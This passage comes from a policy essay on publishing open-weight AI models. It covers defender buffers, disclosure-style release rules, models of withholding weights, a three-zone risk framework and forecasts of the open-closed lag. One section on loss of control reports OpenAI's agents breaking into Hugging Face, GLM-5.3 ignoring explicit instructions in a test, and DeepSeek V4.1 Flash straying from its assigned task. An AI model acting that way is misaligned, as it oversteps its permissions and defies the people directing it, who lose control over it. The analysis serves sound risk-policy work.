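Better forecasting makes F earlier, and delaying the publication of weights makes L longer. Toner supports both, including limited efforts to slow the spread of a particular ability, but she objects to making permanent prevention the goal.

Her examples of how to use the time include teaching operators of critical infrastructure about coming attacks, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. Many of these measures do not need AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the general aim as reducing the harm expected from a given ability once it has spread to a given extent.

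For browser exploits, the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights was less than five months. SC Media, citing Reuters, says the US cybersecurity agency CISA began scanning government systems with Mythos shortly after the government lifted its export order on the model. The government had lifted it by 6 July, so CISA seems to have started about three months into that period, with less than two months left before the weights came out.

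Toner warns that a buffer may be too short, especially if several new threats arrive together. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no buffer for that ability unless they had foreseen the technique.

### Defenders with better models

In *Thoughts on open source AI*, written when Llama 2 was a leading open model, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks describes how a lagging model could be safe even when it is very capable. He imagines that the best open model is always two years behind the best closed one, and that people use the closed model throughout the economy to detect and stop attacks. If people can trust the closed model, and the open one isn't capable enough to do serious damage without being caught, publishing the open model's weights does not lead to catastrophe.

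Marks bases his proposed rule for releasing models on how security researchers disclose flaws. When Google found a way to break SHA-1, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, it announced the problem and gave people 90 days to stop using the method before publishing the details. Under Marks's rule, evaluators would first work out what new harms a model made possible, including after fine-tuning and with help from the best closed model. They would disclose these harms, and the developer could publish the model only when society had defences against them.

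Unlike a security researcher, the developer could not set a deadline after which it would publish regardless. Marks thought Llama 2 enabled no significant new harms, so its developer could have published it immediately. If a model enabled a catastrophe that nobody knew how to prevent, the developer could never publish it.

Marks said he only about half endorsed the argument, mainly because evaluators might miss harms that millions of users would later find. A model that is safe today might also become dangerous when combined with a closed model released a few months later. One commenter thought the rule would amount to a ban for all but the richest developers, since nobody can rule out every new harm. The commenter also doubted that other organisations would have any reason to build the defences or certify that they were ready.

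Z.ai did something similar on a small scale when it warned organisations about flaws and then waited about two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3. Closed models now lead in cyber ability by months, rather than the two years Marks imagined.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, states what an early start for defenders has to achieve. They must put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute for the model and before the public release. If defenders finish at a constant random rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, and the release comes after a time τ, the chance that a defender finishes first is

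μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey assumes a λ of 0.95 a year, which means attackers need about a year on average. The next table combines this with two invented speeds for defenders.

| Time until public release | Defender needs six months on average | Defender needs two years on average |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 7% | 2% |
| Five months | 48% | 16% |
| Two years | 68% | 33% |

A longer delay helps both kinds of defender, but even an unlimited delay would leave the faster defender at 68%, because some attackers would find another route first. The slower defender would gain more from speeding up its own work than from a second two-week delay.

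### Harms that better models cannot quickly stop

A good model can find a software flaw in hours, but people then have to write, test and install a fix. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* reports that only about 1% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found had been fixed when Anthropic announced the model, so nearly all the work remained when the buffer began. Some of those flaws were new discoveries, so this figure does not measure how fast the repairs went afterwards.

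Biology is harder still. Pilz and colleagues warn that it may favour attackers so strongly that even much better models would not give defenders an adequate answer. The disclosure step in Marks's rule could also do harm, because describing a biological weakness may help attackers long before anyone can remove it. Marks mentions the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who thought of the gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population. Esvelt told nobody, not even his adviser, until he was sure the idea favoured defence.

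Better models do little to prevent abusive images either. They may help a website detect and remove an image, but only after someone has made and shared it.

The argument also depends on the better models reaching the people who have to defend themselves. The Decoder reports that Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to a consortium of 11 organisations. Srinivas Mukkamala, chief executive of the security company Securin, told SC Media that governments should focus on testing power grids, hospitals and government networks as an attacker would, and fixing what they find. A hospital that cannot use the best model could still benefit if someone else used it on the hospital's behalf.

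In Commey's model, withholding an AI model's weights can hold back defenders more than skilled attackers. A state agency may be able to steal the AI model, distil it or buy access through an intermediary, while a volunteer who maintains free software usually cannot. At Commey's assumed baseline rates, 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute after a year. If the AI model were equally useful to both groups, publishing it would add more to the defenders' expected ability than to the attackers'.

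This leaves open whether to publish. Casual attackers have almost no other way to get such a model, so a release would give them almost its full benefit. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted weights, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. The rates in Commey's model are also assumptions, because nobody has measured how long each group takes to find a substitute.

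Whole countries can be excluded, as the hospital was. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats open models as a hedge for states that might lose access to foreign closed ones. If the United States also restricted which open models its allies could use, its decisions alone could deprive them of both options. The paper recommends that states keep copies of lawfully obtained weights and the means to run them, so they don't depend on a download site staying available.

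### The dispute over loss of control

The harms so far involve people misusing a model. Loss of control is a different danger, in which an AI system pursues unintended aims and its operators cannot stop it. Toner is less hopeful that adaptation would work here. Societies have long experience with bad actors getting better tools, but no experience with machines more capable than people.

Researchers disagree about how much open models add to this danger. Many think it is mainly a problem for the companies with the best models, since the most capable systems should show the warning signs first. Those companies could then alert everyone else and use the models they had under control to defend against other models. Critics reply that a company might keep quiet, and that researchers have not agreed on what counts as a serious warning. Someone who runs an open model at home also doesn't have to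 take any precautions.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework for open-weight models because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk compared with keeping a model closed. They plan to add it if such evidence appears. Their reading of a small body of evidence is reasonable, but a lack of evidence is not very reassuring when nobody monitors the models.

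In the worst incident of 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, which supports the view that the leading companies are the main concern. But open models also ignore instructions. In one of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly output code from memory to reach the right answers, even though the researchers had told it not to, Help Net Security reports. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash strayed from its assigned task in at least 4.5% of cases in A Security's test, compared with less than 2.5% for the other models, according to Infosecurity Magazine. These are minor lapses, far short of a system that nobody can shut down. Still, no one can switch off all the private copies of GLM-5.3 the way OpenAI can stop every agent on its servers.

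### How small risks add up

A developer can often argue that its model is only slightly more dangerous than those already available. If every developer argues this in turn, the total risk can become large without any single release standing out.

Suppose the best public model gives an attacker a 2% chance of success, and developers may publish anything that raises this chance by no more than a tenth. If each release raises it by the full tenth, the chance is 2.2% after one release, 5.2% after ten and 13.5% after 20. Every release passes this test, although a fixed limit of 5% would have blocked the tenth.

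Tse and colleagues recognise the problem, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They recommend that developers periodically review whether the overall trend in ability has changed the level at which a release becomes unacceptable. They also recommend repeating the relevant tests after any important change to a model's training data, methods or tools, to avoid relying on an old safety assessment.

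The framework sorts models into three zones, which take into account what users could turn a model into after release:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after users modify the model | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of the effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards | Restrict access or release in stages |
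| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release and evaluate the model again |

The red zone depends on fixed limits for particular threats, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a series of small steps should eventually reach it. If a published model turns out to belong there, the developer can't withdraw it, and hosting sites, defenders and governments must deal with the consequences.

Tse and colleagues also make the acceptable level depend on how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. The same model might be acceptable in a country that screens DNA orders and repairs its software quickly, but not in one that does neither. This fits Toner's idea of using the buffer to prepare. A level that varies by country is awkward for a developer, though, because people in even the least prepared countries can download the weights.

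One part of the framework works against the rest. It calls for lighter checks on models well below the frontier, because they add little to what people can already do. As the frontier rises, a model as capable as Mythos Preview will eventually fall into this group. By then it may add little, if many similar models are public and people have repaired the flaws it can exploit. In biology, however, a level of capability that was dangerous in 2026 may be just as dangerous in 2029. To guard against this, developers would have to apply the fixed limits however far behind the frontier a model is, but the framework does not bind them to do so.

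### Whether the lag will grow or shrink

The lag stays the same only if open models improve as fast as closed ones. Suppose open models are five months behind now, and each month they cover r months of the closed models' past progress. They will reach the closed models' present level in 5 / r months, and a year from now they will be 5 + 12(1 − r) months behind.

| Pace of open models (r) | Time to reach today's best closed models | Lag after a year |
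|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 months | 11 months |
| 0.8 | 6.3 months | 7.4 months |
| 1.0 | 5 months | 5 months |
| 1.2 | 4.2 months | 2.6 months |

Even if open models progressed at half the pace of closed ones, within a year people could download models as capable as today's best. Preventing that would take a much sharper slowdown or an end to strong open releases.

In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert expects American closed models to pull clearly ahead. His main reason is that only revenue attracts further investment, and he thinks the Chinese companies behind open models could have trouble raising funds as soon as late 2026. The effect on their models would show three to nine months later, in 2027, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag in November neither confirms nor refutes the forecast.

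His second reason is that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can see how people use their coding agents at work, and may be able to train their models directly on that feedback. Developers whose users run the weights privately learn much less. Lambert also thinks that closed models are already more robust than their scores suggest. But he was surprised that they had not pulled further ahead by mid-2026, given how much more computing their developers have, so he has to explain why the extra computing should start to matter now.

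Pilz and colleagues add that leaders have widened their advantage in the past by raising their spending faster than others and keeping their best methods secret. China's proposed export rules could also lengthen the lag if officials stopped granting automatic licences.

Companies that build closed models might also keep their best ones for internal use. Open models would then seem to catch up even as the real gap grew, because the usual measures compare them with released models. Defenders outside those companies would benefit from the unreleased models only if the companies used them on the defenders' behalf.

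Shared research methods and distillation, by contrast, help open models keep up. Lambert considers distillation helpful to Chinese companies but does not expect changes to it, such as new regulation, to decide how far behind they are. If he is right, Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences against distillation will not lengthen the lag much. He also expects attempts to ban strong open models to fail. Training a model near the frontier costs little compared with serving it to the public, so another country would train and release one.

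A pause in training at the leading closed companies would shrink the lag too. If they released nothing better for three months while open models kept their pace, a five-month lag would fall to two. Open models would not reach any existing level sooner, and might reach it later if their developers depend on learning from new closed models. The pause would also postpone the next dangerous ability, giving society longer to prepare. But defenders who rely on having the better model would lose three months of their lead.
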